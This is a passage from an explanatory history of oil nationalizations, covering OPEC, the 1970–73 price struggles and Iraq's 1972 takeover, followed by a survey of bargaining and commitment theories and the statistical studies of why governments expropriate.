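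The largest change was the loss of spare capacity in the United States, meaning production that can start quickly to replace oil lost elsewhere. In June 1967, during a war with Israel, several Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States, Britain and West Germany. The embargo failed because the companies used spare capacity to send Europe oil from the Western Hemisphere and Indonesia. American output peaked around 1970 and fell by 13 percent over the next six years. By 1972 Texas, which had restricted its wells for decades to support the price, was letting them run at full capacity, so the United States had no extra production left to send to Europe.

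### OPEC's weak first decade

Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in Baghdad in September 1960, a month after Exxon's second price cut. They wanted stable prices and a say in any change, and they promised to support any member that came under pressure from the companies. The companies refused for years to negotiate with OPEC and insisted on dealing with each country separately, according to Gjerde, a historian at the Norwegian Petroleum Museum.

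OPEC stopped further cuts in the posted price and persuaded most of the companies to treat royalties as a cost, which raised the tax they paid. According to Shell figures for the Eastern Hemisphere cited in Petrini (2014), *Public Interest, Private Profits*, governments' receipts rose from 71 cents a barrel in 1960 to 86 cents in 1970, while the majors' earnings fell from 57 cents to 33. Much of the companies' loss came about because market prices fell while the posted price did not.

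But OPEC could not limit production. Its members differed widely in their reserves and their need for money, and Iran in particular wanted to produce more. In 1968 OPEC declared that governments should set the posted price and own part of the concessions. It could not enforce either demand, so any progress depended on what individual members were willing to risk.

### Libya, 1970

Libya had divided its oil among many companies, and independents produced nearly 70 percent of it. Its oil was low in sulfur and close to Europe. Egypt had closed the Suez Canal in 1967, so oil from the Persian Gulf had to travel around Africa, which made Libyan oil even more valuable.

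In September 1969 a group of officers led by Muammar Qaddafi overthrew Libya's king. By May 1970 the new government was demanding another 79 cents a barrel on a posted price of $2.23, the CIA reported. When the companies refused, Libya ordered production cuts, which it said were for conservation. It cut Occidental's output from 800,000 barrels a day to 400,000.

The timing favored Libya. In the spring Syria had closed the pipeline that carried Saudi oil to the Mediterranean. The American embassy in Tripoli estimated that the closure and Libya's production cuts together removed a million barrels a day of oil supply near Europe, when tankers were already scarce. Libya had also saved enough money to do without some of its revenue.

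Occidental had no other crude for its European refineries, and a company in that position would give way first. To see why, suppose two companies each produce 800,000 barrels a day in Libya, at a profit of 30 cents a barrel. One has no other oil, and the other produces 7.2 million barrels a day elsewhere. Libya wants another 10 cents a barrel and will halve their Libyan output if they refuse.

Refusing costs each company up to $120,000 a day in lost profit, while accepting costs it $80,000. The company with only Libyan oil should therefore accept. The larger company has to expect other governments to demand the same 10 cents, which would raise its bill to $800,000 a day. It would therefore rather lose the Libyan oil, which it can probably replace from its other fields.

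In July Armand Hammer, the head of Occidental, asked Exxon to supply him with crude at cost so he could hold out. Exxon offered oil only at the price it charged other outside buyers. Exxon's company history says that this was its lowest contract price, that it offered to help Occidental get similar oil from Shell, and that even oil at cost would not have stopped Qaddafi. That may be true, but Exxon's offer would have kept Occidental's refineries running without protecting Occidental's profit on cheap Libyan crude.

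Occidental settled on September 4. The posted price rose by 30 cents to $2.53 and was to rise another 2 cents a year for five years, according to GEO ExPro. Libya also raised the companies' tax rate from 50 percent to between 54 and 58 percent, in place of the back payments it was claiming.

The majors wanted to resist. BP and Shell told the British foreign secretary that they would stand firm "at whatever cost locally", because if Libya could dictate the posted price, other governments would try to do the same. The majors' representatives met in New York in late September, and the CIA reported that they assumed Libya was bluffing.

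The State Department objected to their plan. It feared that Libya would shut down production and that European governments would then make their own deals with Qaddafi, or even seize refineries that refused to process the oil. Peter Flanigan, a White House aide, noted that Europe and Japan would pay most of any increase and that American industry would gain a competitive advantage. Socal and Texaco signed by September 30, and Shell gave in last, on October 16.

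Petrini finds no support in the documents for the view, which some writers have drawn from such remarks, that Washington and the companies planned the higher prices. He argues that the companies' profit per barrel had been falling for years and that they saw a chance to restore it once they could pass higher taxes on to customers. The sequence of events fits his view, since the majors resisted until it became clear that their home government would not support a confrontation.

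Other producing countries quickly followed Libya's example. By the end of the year Gulf governments had a 55 percent tax rate, and Venezuela had raised its rate to 60 percent. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970), the American ambassador wrote that the oil companies' senior executives remembered Mosaddeq's defeat, but that many officials in the producing countries had not witnessed it and were more likely to be guided by Libya's success.

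### Tehran and Tripoli, 1971

In January 1971 Libya asked for another increase, arguing that the other producers now had what it had won in September. The companies called this leapfrogging and saw no end to it, so they decided to offer all of OPEC a single five-year agreement. Fifteen companies in Libya also promised to share oil with any member of the group that lost production there, which was close to what Hammer had asked for six months earlier. The Justice Department gave the companies antitrust clearance.

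President Nixon sent John Irwin, the under secretary of state, to see the shah. Irwin reported in *Under Secretary's Meeting with Shah* that he told the shah the United States wanted a stable supply and was not representing the companies. The shah said Iran could not impose its terms on Libya or Venezuela, and he threatened serious trouble if the companies made a Gulf agreement depend on agreements with those two countries. He promised that the Gulf states would keep to a five-year deal even if Libya later got more.

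American officials accepted this assurance and urged the companies to negotiate separately in the Gulf and Libya. The independents distrusted the plan. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they had joined the common front "to save their skins" and feared that the majors, which depended more on the Gulf, would sacrifice them in Libya.

The companies signed an agreement with six Gulf governments in Tehran on February 14, 1971, under threat of an embargo. The Press' *Agreement on oil* (1971) reported that it raised the posted price by 35 cents a barrel, with further yearly increases, and confirmed the 55 percent tax rate. *OPEC Oil* (1971), a State Department intelligence note, put the immediate gain in government revenue at almost 30 percent. Libya settled in Tripoli that spring for an increase of about 90 cents a barrel, part of which reflected its location and low-sulfur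 oil.

The shah technically kept his promise not to reopen the Tehran agreement, but in July the consortium agreed to pay Iran a port fee worth $12 million to $15 million a year, according to the State Department's *Consortium Agreement with Iran*.

Washington's advice probably weakened the companies' united front, which was already fragile. It depended on a threat to reject all the producing governments' terms at once, but the companies could not have replaced the Gulf's oil if its governments had refused to back down. Resources' *OPEC victories in 1971* attributed the settlements to shrewd bargaining in unusual conditions and described a lasting OPEC cartel as doubtful, but it predicted that the next dispute, over ownership, would be harder.

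### Algeria, Libya and Iraq

Algeria took 51 percent of the French oil companies there in February 1971. Its share of France's oil supply fell from 27 percent in 1970 to 7 percent in 1971. One French company withdrew, and another, CFP, negotiated a settlement with Algeria's national oil company. In December Libya nationalized BP's half of the large Sarir field to punish Britain for letting Iran occupy three islands in the Gulf as British forces were leaving.

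The former owners sued buyers of the nationalized oil, as Anglo-Iranian had done twenty years earlier. In June 1972 the CIA judged that these lawsuits had stopped Algeria and Libya from selling much of it, according to a memorandum reprinted in the *Foreign Relations* volume *Documents on Iran and Iraq, 1969–1972*.

Iraq's dispute with the oil companies began earlier. In 1961 it took back more than 99 percent of the Iraq Petroleum Company's concession, all the area the company was not yet working. This included North Rumaila, a rich field the company had discovered. The company's owners responded by denying Iraq the better royalty terms that other OPEC members received. In *Oil Companies Hold Down Production in Iraq*, Blair (1977) argues that the British and American owners also restricted Iraqi output to maximize their profits worldwide, over French objections. Iraq's share of Middle Eastern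 production fell from 18 percent to 8 percent during the 1960s.

The price agreements of 1971 made matters worse by raising the cost of oil shipped from the Mediterranean, where the pipeline from Iraq's northern fields ended, above that of Gulf oil. In early 1972 the Iraq Petroleum Company cut northern output from about 1.1 million barrels a day to 650,000. It had a commercial reason, but the Iraqi government saw the cut as punishment after failed negotiations. On June 1 the government nationalized the northern fields, but not those of the company's affiliate in the south.

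Katz, in *Iraqi Nationalization of IPC*, advised the State Department to support a boycott, mainly as a warning to other producers. The American share of the lost property was worth at most about $50 million, and he thought the companies' stubbornness might be partly to blame. He also wanted to stop France from rushing to buy the oil. But France's CFP, which got more of its crude from Iraq than from anywhere else, signed a ten-year contract for nearly a quarter of the output of Kirkuk, the main northern field.

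Iraq and the companies settled on February 28, 1973. The companies received 15 million tons of crude, worth $300 million to $350 million, for both the 1961 and 1972 takeovers. In return they paid Iraq about the same amount, $350 million, in back taxes and other claims, according to the CIA's *Iraq* (1973). Eliot writes in *Settlement to Iraqi Oil Dispute* that the companies also recovered about $70 million in old loans. He expected the shah and the Saudi oil minister to ask why the companies had treated an enemy so well.

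### Participation

The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, preferred participation, in which the state would own a share and the companies would stay to produce and sell the oil. Aramco's owners resisted until Saudi Arabia threatened to reduce their output. In March 1972 they accepted a 20 percent state share in principle.

The companies and governments then argued over whether a share meant stock, oil or profit, and disagreed even more about compensation. The companies wanted payment for future profits, while the governments wanted to pay only for equipment. The final agreement, in force from January 1973, gave participating Gulf states 25 percent immediately and 51 percent by 1982. The price was an adjusted book value, roughly what the companies had spent on the assets minus depreciation, with an allowance for inflation but nothing for oil still in the ground.

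This gradual plan did not last long. Kuwait's parliament refused to approve it, and Libya took 51 percent of most of the companies there in 1973. Iran already formally owned its fields, so the shah demanded control of operations. That year the consortium's members became buyers with a long-term contract, and the national company took charge of production.

### October to December 1973

By the autumn of 1973 market prices had risen above posted prices, and the Gulf governments wanted to revise the Tehran agreement. They met the companies in Vienna on October 8, two days after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The companies offered about 15 percent more, but the governments wanted roughly double the existing price. The companies asked for time to consult the consuming countries. On October 16 six governments, including Iran, announced a new posted price without the companies' agreement.

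| Date | Posted price of Saudi light crude | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | $1.80 | The companies |
| February 1971 | $2.18 | Companies and Gulf governments together |
| October 1, 1973 | $3.01 | Earlier agreements, adjusted for inflation and a weaker dollar |
| October 16, 1973 | $5.12 | Six Gulf governments |
| January 1, 1974 | $11.65 | Six Gulf governments |

In a separate decision on October 17, Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production by at least 5 percent a month until Israel withdrew from the territories it had occupied in 1967. In the following days, the Arab producers also banned all oil shipments to the United States, and later to the Netherlands. Iran had helped to raise the price, but it did not join the cuts or the embargo and kept exporting to everyone.

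The ban on particular countries largely failed. The companies sent Arab oil to permitted customers and other oil to the Netherlands. Sampson reports that they tripled deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, so the Dutch suffered no more than the average shortage.

Cutting total production was far more effective. By December the world outside the Communist countries had lost about 4.4 million barrels a day, or roughly 9 percent of its supply, and no one had enough spare capacity to replace it. Frightened buyers bid up the price, and some offered Iran more than $17 a barrel at an auction that month. The Gulf governments then set their new price of $11.65. They might have raised the price without the cuts, but probably not so far or so fast.

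During the shortage, the home states tried to get oil for themselves. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, asked BP and Shell to spare Britain from cuts. Both refused, even though his government owned nearly half of BP. The companies had to spread the shortage across many countries, and favoring one would have invited reprisals from the rest. The United States worked for a military disengagement between Israel and its neighbors, and most of the Arab states lifted their embargo against the United States in March 1974.

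### The last takeovers and what they cost

When the embargo ended, foreign companies still owned large parts of the fields in Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia. Their governments, which could already set the price and order production cuts, then bought out the companies.

| Country | What the state took | What the owners received |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Northern fields in 1972, and the south in stages from 1973 to 1975 | For the north, oil worth $300–350 million, against about $350 million in back taxes and claims |
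| Kuwait | 60% in 1974 and the other 40% in 1975 | About $50 million for the last 40% |
| Venezuela | The whole industry on January 1, 1976 | About $1 billion, mostly in bonds |
| Saudi Arabia | 25% of Aramco in 1973, 60% in 1974 and the rest by 1980 | Payments based on book value |

BP and Gulf asked Kuwait for about $2 billion for their remaining 40 percent stake. They accepted a small fraction of that because they wanted to keep buying Kuwaiti oil, and Kuwait could sell to others. By the mid-1970s the companies were settling for terms close to those Mosaddeq had offered, which was compensation for physical property but not for lost profits.

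Venezuela prepared more carefully than most producing states. Under a 1971 law, the companies' concessions and equipment would pass to the state as the contracts expired from 1983 on. The companies therefore had little reason to invest in the meantime, which gave both sides a reason to settle early. After the takeover, the companies sold Venezuela technical help and bought much of its oil.

Aramco's former owners kept a similar role in Saudi Arabia, running the fields for a fee and marketing most of the production. The Saudi government gained ownership, and with it the power to decide how much to pump, without losing the engineers or the customers.

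### Why there was no second 1953

In 1953 the United States helped overthrow an Iranian government that had no allies among the other oil producers. In the 1970s nearly all the producers were making demands, and some of the most important were friendly to the United States. The shah needed more oil revenue to pay for the weapons he was buying, largely from the United States, and according to the State Department he had been threatening the consortium with unilateral legislation since 1969. Washington could hardly remove the ruler it had helped restore, especially when it expected him to guard the Gulf after Britain withdrew.

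The United States had fewer options with its opponents. It was occupied with the war in Vietnam, and Iraq had broken off diplomatic relations with it in 1967. American officials also feared that open hostility to Libya would provoke it into cutting off oil to Europe.

Covert action continued, though. In 1972 Nixon approved secret aid to Kurdish rebels in Iraq at the shah's request, but the aim was to tie down the Iraqi army rather than to recover the oil fields. The CIA's role in Iraq's 1968 coup is less clear. *Oil Sovereignty, American Foreign Policy, and the 1968 Coup in Iraq* (Wolfe-Hunnicutt, 2018) notes that the coup overthrew a government that was moving toward nationalization, and that the new rulers delayed it. Some scholars argue that the CIA helped to engineer the coup. If they are right, covert action gave the companies four more years before nationalization.

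The home states also disagreed about whether the companies were worth defending. In June 1972 the Dutch proposed that consuming countries use their oil stocks to support the companies in negotiations. According to the State Department's *Intelligence Note Prepared in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, other governments put off the proposal because they had little interest in protecting firms that were mostly American, British and Dutch. As long as the oil kept coming, its ownership seemed to these governments to be the companies' problem.

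When the oil embargo began in late 1973, military force became an option again. British officials thought the United States might seize oil fields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi if the embargo continued. But an invasion risked sabotage and a confrontation with the Soviet Union, and the embargo ended before the United States had to decide whether to invade.

### Iran in 1951 and Iraq in 1972

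Iraq's nationalization is the best comparison with Iran's. Some of the same companies organized a boycott, and the American government supported it. In June 1972 the CIA thought Iraq had chosen a poor time to nationalize and was in an extremely weak position. But by March 1973 Iraq was producing 2 million barrels a day, more than ever before.

| | Iran, 1951 | Iraq, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers | The boycotting companies owned or chartered nearly all of them | Surplus tankers were easy to charter |
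| Buyers | Almost none | CFP, the Soviet bloc and other Western companies |
| Skills | Iranians could run the industry, despite public claims that they could not | Iraqis already ran the northern fields almost entirely |
| Spare capacity | Other countries more than replaced the lost oil | Ample in June 1972, but scarcer as demand recovered |
| Great power support | The Soviet Union gave little help, and the United States backed the boycott and then the coup | The Soviet Union gave technical help and bought some oil, while France broke with the boycott |
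| Other income | Very little foreign exchange | About $300 million a year from other oil, and $650 million in reserves |

Skills explain little of the difference, since Iranians had also kept their installations in good order. Spare capacity explains less than one might expect, because when Iraq acted, Venezuela and Libya were producing below capacity and Saudi Arabia and Iran were expanding. The CIA therefore expected the companies to replace Iraq's oil without much trouble.

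The availability of tankers mattered more. The CIA's *Soviet Capability to Absorb Middle Eastern Oil* (1972) reported that tankers with a total capacity of 10 million to 20 million tons were available outside the Communist countries. The CIA saw this surplus as a weakness for Iraq, because the companies could use it to haul more oil from the Gulf. But buyers without a fleet could also charter these tankers, an option that Iran's would-be customers had not had.

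Soviet support was useful but limited. Soviet engineers helped bring North Rumaila into production in April 1972, which gave Iraq some experience of selling oil without the majors. But the CIA estimated that within a year the Soviet Union could absorb only about 100,000 barrels a day of Middle Eastern oil and place another 100,000 in other Communist countries. Together, those amounts were about a fifth of what Iraq's northern fields could produce.

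Iraq could also afford to wait. It had left the southern fields with the companies, so it still received tax on their output, and the companies had something to lose if the dispute got worse. The CIA calculated that Iraq's reserves could cover the lost foreign exchange for 18 months even if it sold no northern oil. Other Arab states pledged $130 million in aid, though only about $75 million arrived that year, as short-term loans.

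Iraq's northern fields exported nothing in the first weeks after the takeover, but they averaged about 600,000 barrels a day over the second half of 1972, close to what the companies had been producing there just before the takeover. Iran had sold almost nothing for more than two years after its 1951 nationalization.

Willing buyers therefore seem to have made the greatest difference between Iran's nationalization in 1951 and Iraq's in 1972, and money and tankers gave Iraq time to find them. In 1951, Anglo-Iranian's rivals had plenty of crude and feared that other countries would follow Iran's example. In 1972, CFP, one of the owners Iraq had just expropriated, also feared that nationalization would spread, but it was short of oil and Iraq had offered it special treatment.

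## Why and when governments nationalize: theories and evidence

Willing buyers help explain how Iraq kept the oil fields it took in 1972, but not why so many governments took over oil fields and mines in the same few years, or why very few did so in the 1980s and 1990s. Economists and political scientists have tried to explain the timing with theories of bargaining and statistics on past takeovers.

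### The obsolescing bargain

The American economist Raymond Vernon published the best-known theory in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), building on work by Edith Penrose and Charles Kindleberger. Kindleberger had compared a foreign investment to a sale with one buyer and one seller, where the two sides' bargaining strength decides the terms.

Vernon explained how that strength shifts from the company to the host government over time. The table follows the account in Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*.

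| Stage | What the company has | What the government has |
|---|---|---|
| Before the investment | Money, skills and the choice of other countries | The right to grant access to the resource |
| After the company has built the wells or the mine | Skills the country still lacks | Power over assets the company cannot move |
| Once skills have spread | Any technology that local firms cannot copy | The assets, and people who can run them |

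At first the government has to offer generous terms, because the company could go elsewhere. If the project then turns out to be much more profitable than either side expected, large profits leave the country under a contract that now looks like a mistake to the government. It can then demand higher taxes, a share of the company or all of it, because the company cannot move its wells. In Vernon's term, the original bargain has "obsolesced".

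Companies invest even when they can foresee expropriation. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, suggests that governments in risky countries compensate investors for the risk by selling mineral rights cheaply. The low price may attract investment, but it also gives a later government good reason to object to the terms.

Vernon's theory correctly predicts the direction of change in the oil industry but not its timing. The table implies that Iran should have won in 1951, but it lost because the companies still had the tankers and the customers. For oil, access to buyers therefore also belongs in the company's column, as long as the majors can deny it to a government.

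### Industries where companies kept their power

Vernon's theory has done much worse outside mining and oil. A manufacturer's investments tend to be smaller and easier to move, and its technology is harder to copy. If it keeps supplying new products and methods, the country continues to need it. Eden and her co-authors cite several studies that support this:

- Stephen Kobrin used foreign companies' ownership shares to measure their bargaining success. He found little sign that manufacturers lost power over time, particularly in high technology.
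- Sushil Vachani studied American, British and European subsidiaries in India from 1973 to 1985. Companies with more advanced technology and larger investments protected their position better in the long run.
- Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found that Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they wanted to enter the market. The carmakers grew stronger afterward, as they built ties with local firms and promised more technology.

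A data center may be more like a car plant than an oil field in this respect, because its owner has to keep replacing the chips.

Even resource companies could sometimes protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy program by moving their rigs out of the country, canceling new investments and getting the American government to support them.

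By the 1990s many scholars thought Vernon's whole theory of the obsolescing bargain was out of date. Ramamurti (2001) argues in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'* that bargaining now happens on two levels. The host and home governments first agree on general rules for investment, which limit what the host government can later demand from a company. Eden and her co-authors keep Vernon's focus on each side's goals, resources and constraints but drop the assumption that the company always loses ground. In their version, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, and the obsolescing bargain is a special case.

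The numbers seemed to support the critics. Vivoda's thesis chapter *Extant Literature and Hypotheses* cites a count of 83 expropriations in developing countries in 1974 alone, but only 11 from 1981 to 1992. Of 1,393 changes that developing countries made to their investment rules between 1991 and 2001, about 94 percent favored foreign investors.

Vivoda still thinks the critics went too far. An oil company cannot easily threaten to leave after spending billions on wells, and he expected to find that the companies had lost power again in Russia, Venezuela and Iran in the 2000s. His own model, which he later published as *Bargaining model for the international oil industry*, also includes the other relationships and bargains around a deal between a company and a host state.

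These broader models are more realistic than Vernon's but harder to prove wrong. Vivoda's thesis uses 19 variables, and he judges bargaining power by the outcome, which he admits is close to circular. If we infer a company's power from the final terms, we cannot then use that power to explain them. Vernon's theory makes a clearer prediction, and it works best where the investment is large and fixed and the technology changes slowly.

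### The commitment problem

A foreign company can often produce oil more cheaply than the state can, so a government should do better by letting the company operate and taxing it heavily, with a higher rate when the oil price is high. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin ask in a VoxEU article why governments seize oil fields instead.

Their answer is that nobody can make the government keep its word, because it controls the courts and police that would enforce the contract it signed. Its promise not to seize the field is believable only if keeping it will be worth more to the government than breaking it. Economists call this a commitment problem.

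Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, give a formal version. If the government does not mind risk, their condition for a seizure simplifies to:

(1 − t)·π > δ·(C − S) + R

- π is this year's profit from the field, and t is the share the government already receives in tax. The left side is therefore the company's share, which the government would gain at once.
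- C is the future value to the government of leaving the company in charge, and S is the future value of running the field itself.
- δ is the weight the government puts on the future, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as on the present).
- R is the cost of retaliation, such as lawsuits, a boycott or a coup.

Suppose the tax share is 50 percent and the right side is 40. At a profit of 60, a seizure would bring in only 30 more, so the government leaves the company alone. At a profit of 100, it would bring in 50 more, so the government seizes the field. The turning point is a profit of 80.

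The next table splits that 40 into its parts and changes one part at a time. In the starting case, C − S is 25, δ is 0.8 and R is 20. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Right side | Government seizes if profit exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 |
| Local engineers improve, so C − S falls to 10 | 28 | 56 |
| New buyers appear, so R falls to 10 | 30 | 60 |
| The government fears losing power, so δ falls to 0.4 | 30 | 60 |
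| The tax share rises to 60 percent | 40 | 100 |

The second row represents Vernon's spread of skills. The last row understates the effect of the tax, because a higher tax share also makes the company's future operations worth more to the government.

The decision depends on what the government expects, and the government can be wrong. Mosaddeq clearly expected a lower R than Iran got. R also includes domestic politics, so it could be small or even negative if the seizure is popular. Mahdavi, a political scientist who studies nationalization, told UC Santa Barbara that nationalizing is a gamble that brings a leader a lot of money now and helps secure his rule. A leader who may lose power within a year has little reason to worry about output ten years later.

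### Why companies sign contracts that fail

If both sides understand this rule, they should be able to write contracts that never tempt the government to nationalize, but they often fail. Stroebel and van Benthem offer two reasons, both involving the government's need for a steady income.

Suppose oil costs nothing to produce and sells for $20 or $100 a barrel with equal probability. A large company can average out good and bad years, but a government that depends on oil revenue may have to cut its budget sharply in a bad one. The ideal contract would pay the government $60 a barrel whatever the price. At $100, however, the government could gain another $40 a barrel by seizing the field. If a seizure would cost it the equivalent of $25 a barrel, a contract that deters seizure has to pay it at least $75 in good years. The company can then afford to pay only $45 in bad years.

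The company also cannot know exactly what a seizure would cost the government, because much depends on domestic politics. Suppose the cost is usually $45 but is $25 one time in ten. If the contract pays the government $60 when the price is high, it will avoid seizure nine times out of ten in those years. The company can still break even if it pays $56 when the price is low. The government might well prefer a contract that pays $60 and $56 to one that pays $75 and $45, even though the first will sometimes end in a seizure.

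Real contracts have a simpler flaw, which is that the government's share of each extra dollar usually stays the same as the oil price rises. Stroebel and van Benthem used a commercial database to calculate taxes at different oil prices under 2,468 contracts in 38 countries. For each extra dollar on the price of a barrel, Norway's government took about 63 cents and Egypt's took 39 cents, whether oil was at $60 or $100. Angola was the only clear exception, with the government's take rising from 65 cents to 76. When the rate is constant, the company's profit keeps growing as the price rises, and so does the reward for seizing it.

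A contract could reduce the temptation to expropriate by taxing high profits at a higher rate. At the extreme, the state owns everything and pays the company a flat fee, which leaves little to seize. But the government then bears the loss when the price falls.

Companies can also delay investment, production and tax payments. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022) report in FREE Policy Briefs that, among the majors' oil projects that began production between 1974 and 1999, all three came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. The delay means the government still has benefits to wait for, which raises C in the rule above.

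Another solution is a treaty that lets investors sue a government before an international tribunal. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that because of such treaties, governments can no longer easily renegotiate, so they have to get the first contract right. But in Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal's model, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, a few poor countries that sign treaties can push all the others into signing too, and every one of them ends up worse off.

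### Prices and takeovers

The rule predicts more seizures when profits are high, and most of the statistical evidence supports this. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines takeovers of foreign oil companies from 1960 to 2006. An early version covered 73 nationalizations up to 2002. Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was high relative to its long-term trend and when political institutions were weak. The study compared each country with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Libya could not drive the result.

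Their theory depends on the further assumption that a company cannot commit to paying high taxes either. Taxes therefore have to stay moderate, which leaves a large profit to seize when the price jumps. Stroebel and van Benthem object that oil companies do not usually break tax agreements. This is fair if it refers to open refusal to pay, but the majors had spent decades moving profits between affiliates and arguing over definitions, so a government had some reason to doubt that a higher rate would bring in all the expected revenue.

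In their own tests, Stroebel and van Benthem also find more expropriations when oil prices are high. They report that countries with more experience producing oil were more likely to expropriate, as Vernon would expect, and that countries with more to lose from expropriating were less likely to do so.

Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, followed the eight largest developing-world exporters of each of seven minerals (bauxite, copper, lead, nickel, silver, tin and zinc) from 1960 to 2002. He defined expropriation broadly, as any act that gave the government more than its contract allowed. He found 50 cases: 20 seizures of assets, 12 forced increases in the state's share and 18 tax increases aimed at mining companies.

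Duncan defined a boom as a year when a mineral's real price was at least 50 percent above its long-term average. An expropriation occurred in 10.1 percent of boom years and 1.5 percent of other years. Boom years made up 7 percent of the data but accounted for 34 percent of the expropriations.

Poverty and upheaval mattered much less than business executives believed. Duncan found no reliable link between expropriation and economic growth, trade deficits, changes of government or constitutional crises. He found some evidence that expropriation was more common within five years of independence, but it weakened once he controlled for the decade and for democracy. He also found 11 expropriations in Australia and Canada between 1960 and 1996. The rates there were 9.3 percent in boom years and 1.3 percent otherwise, almost the same as in the developing countries. Rich countries with stable governments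 apparently respond to a windfall in much the same way, although they may prefer a tax to a seizure.

### Watching the neighbors

Profit does not explain why governments so often nationalize around the same time. In *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry*, Mahdavi (2014) studied 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and dated each nationalization to the year a country set up a majority state-owned oil company.

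In Mahdavi's model, an average country has about a 1 percent chance of nationalizing in a given year. A very high oil price raises this to about 4 percent, and OPEC membership raises it to almost 5 percent. The chance also rises after other countries nationalize, especially countries in the same region, but most of this effect is gone after two years. He argues that the first government to act takes the risk of retaliation and makes nationalizing safer for the rest.

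Mahdavi, writing for the Institute for Sustainable Energy Policy, argues that leaders also nationalize when they see other governments getting better deals. His example is the shah of Iran, who accepted the oil companies' terms in 1971 but demanded more when the companies offered the Arab states a better arrangement.

The evidence that governments nationalize when they feel cheated is thinner than the evidence on prices. Few countries published how they divided their oil revenue, so Mahdavi used OPEC membership as a rough sign that a government felt this way. But OPEC's members were also large exporters with a lot to gain from a takeover. Mahdavi supports the argument by comparing Iran, which received 27 percent of the revenue from its oil from 1943 to 1951, with Saudi Arabia, which received 62 percent. Iran nationalized in 1951, and Saudi Arabia waited until the 1970s. The comparison fits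 the argument, but Iran also had an elected parliament, a strong nationalist movement and an oil company half owned by a foreign government, and Saudi Arabia had none of these.

Another problem is that he dates nationalization to the founding of a state oil company, which can easily miss the year when the state took control. He counts Iraq as having nationalized in the early 1960s, when it took back unused land and founded its state company, but foreign companies went on producing nearly all of Iraq's oil until 1972.

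### Cycles

Governments that nationalize an industry often privatize it later. *Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (Chang, Hevia and Loayza, 2010) describes waves of both. In Latin America, private ownership spread from the 1870s to the 1920s, and nationalizations followed in the 1930s. Private ownership grew again after the Second World War, declined in the 1960s and 1970s, and recovered in the early 1990s.

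One explanation for why countries nationalize and later privatize is a trade-off between equality and efficiency. In a private industry, people earn more if they produce more, so they work harder but incomes are unequal. A state that owns the industry cannot resist sharing out the income, which leaves little reward for effort. The country nationalizes when the price of the resource is high, because inequality is then the bigger problem, and privatizes when the price is low, because efficiency then matters more.

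In the model, a higher cost of nationalizing makes governments do it less often. Surprisingly, it also makes them slower to privatize what they already own, because selling an industry is more attractive to a government that can take it back.

Bolivia is their main example. It confiscated Standard Oil's property in 1937, invited foreign companies back in the 1950s, and nationalized Gulf's operations in 1969, paying $78 million, a fraction of their worth. A 1972 law encouraged foreign investment again. The country privatized much of the industry in the 1990s and renationalized it in 2006.

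Only the last of these takeovers clearly fits the theory that high prices lead to nationalization. Oil was cheap in 1969, but Gulf's new fields had just started to pay off and profits had risen several times over, which looks more like Vernon's obsolescing bargain. The wave of the 1930s came during a depression, and Iran nationalized in 1951 when prices were low. High prices can make profits tempting to a government, but so can a big discovery or a successful investment.

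The assumption that state ownership makes incomes more equal is also doubtful. The historical research that Chang et al. cite shows that many nationalizations targeted groups the public saw as unfairly rich, including ethnic minorities in Southeast Asia. But a leader who takes over an oil industry can spend the revenue on his supporters instead of the poor.

### Democracies and dictatorships

The main studies disagree about which kind of government is more dangerous to an investor.

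| Study | What it counts | More common in |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan | Seizures, forced share sales and new taxes in seven mining industries | Democracies |
| Guriev and colleagues | Nationalizations of foreign oil companies | Countries with weak democracy and few checks on the leader |
| Mahdavi | New oil companies with majority state ownership | Dictatorships |

In Duncan's model, a full dictatorship has a 6 percent chance of expropriating during a price boom in the 1960s or 1970s, and a full democracy has a 50 percent chance. He suggests that politicians who may soon lose an election care less about the future, which would mean a lower δ. Guriev and his co-authors expect democracies to expropriate less, because parliaments and courts can stop a leader from taking money now at the country's expense later.

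The conflict is more likely to come from how the studies compare countries than from their different definitions. A democracy may find it easier to pass a tax than to send in troops, but Duncan got similar results when he tested seizures, share sales and taxes separately, although he had only 12 to 20 cases of each. His figures on democracy compare countries with each other, so a few democratic exporters such as Jamaica could have a large influence. Guriev's team compared each country with itself over time, which is usually the better method. Mahdavi's result is in the same direction as theirs, but he calls his support for it weak to modest.

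"Democracy" also combines elections with checks on power, and the two can have opposing effects. Iran's parliament pushed for nationalization in 1951, and Kuwait's refused to approve the gradual purchase its government had negotiated with the companies. In both cases an elected body wanted to go further than the ruler did. For oil, the evidence leans toward weak institutions as the greater risk, but the type of government alone is a poor basis for prediction.

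### Did high prices cause the takeovers of the 1970s?

Most oil nationalizations took place in the 1970s, when prices reached record levels, but high prices don't fully explain them. Algeria and Iraq took over oil fields before the price jump of late 1973, while Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia bought out their remaining foreign owners after it. State control helped to raise the price, which then encouraged more state control.

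The two are hard to separate statistically. All producers face roughly the same world price, so the price jump of 1973–74 is a single event, however many countries a study includes. Comparing each country with itself over time does not solve this. In Mahdavi's model, the predicted risk of nationalization rose that year in all 29 countries still in his data. Qatar's rose from 35 to 62 percent.

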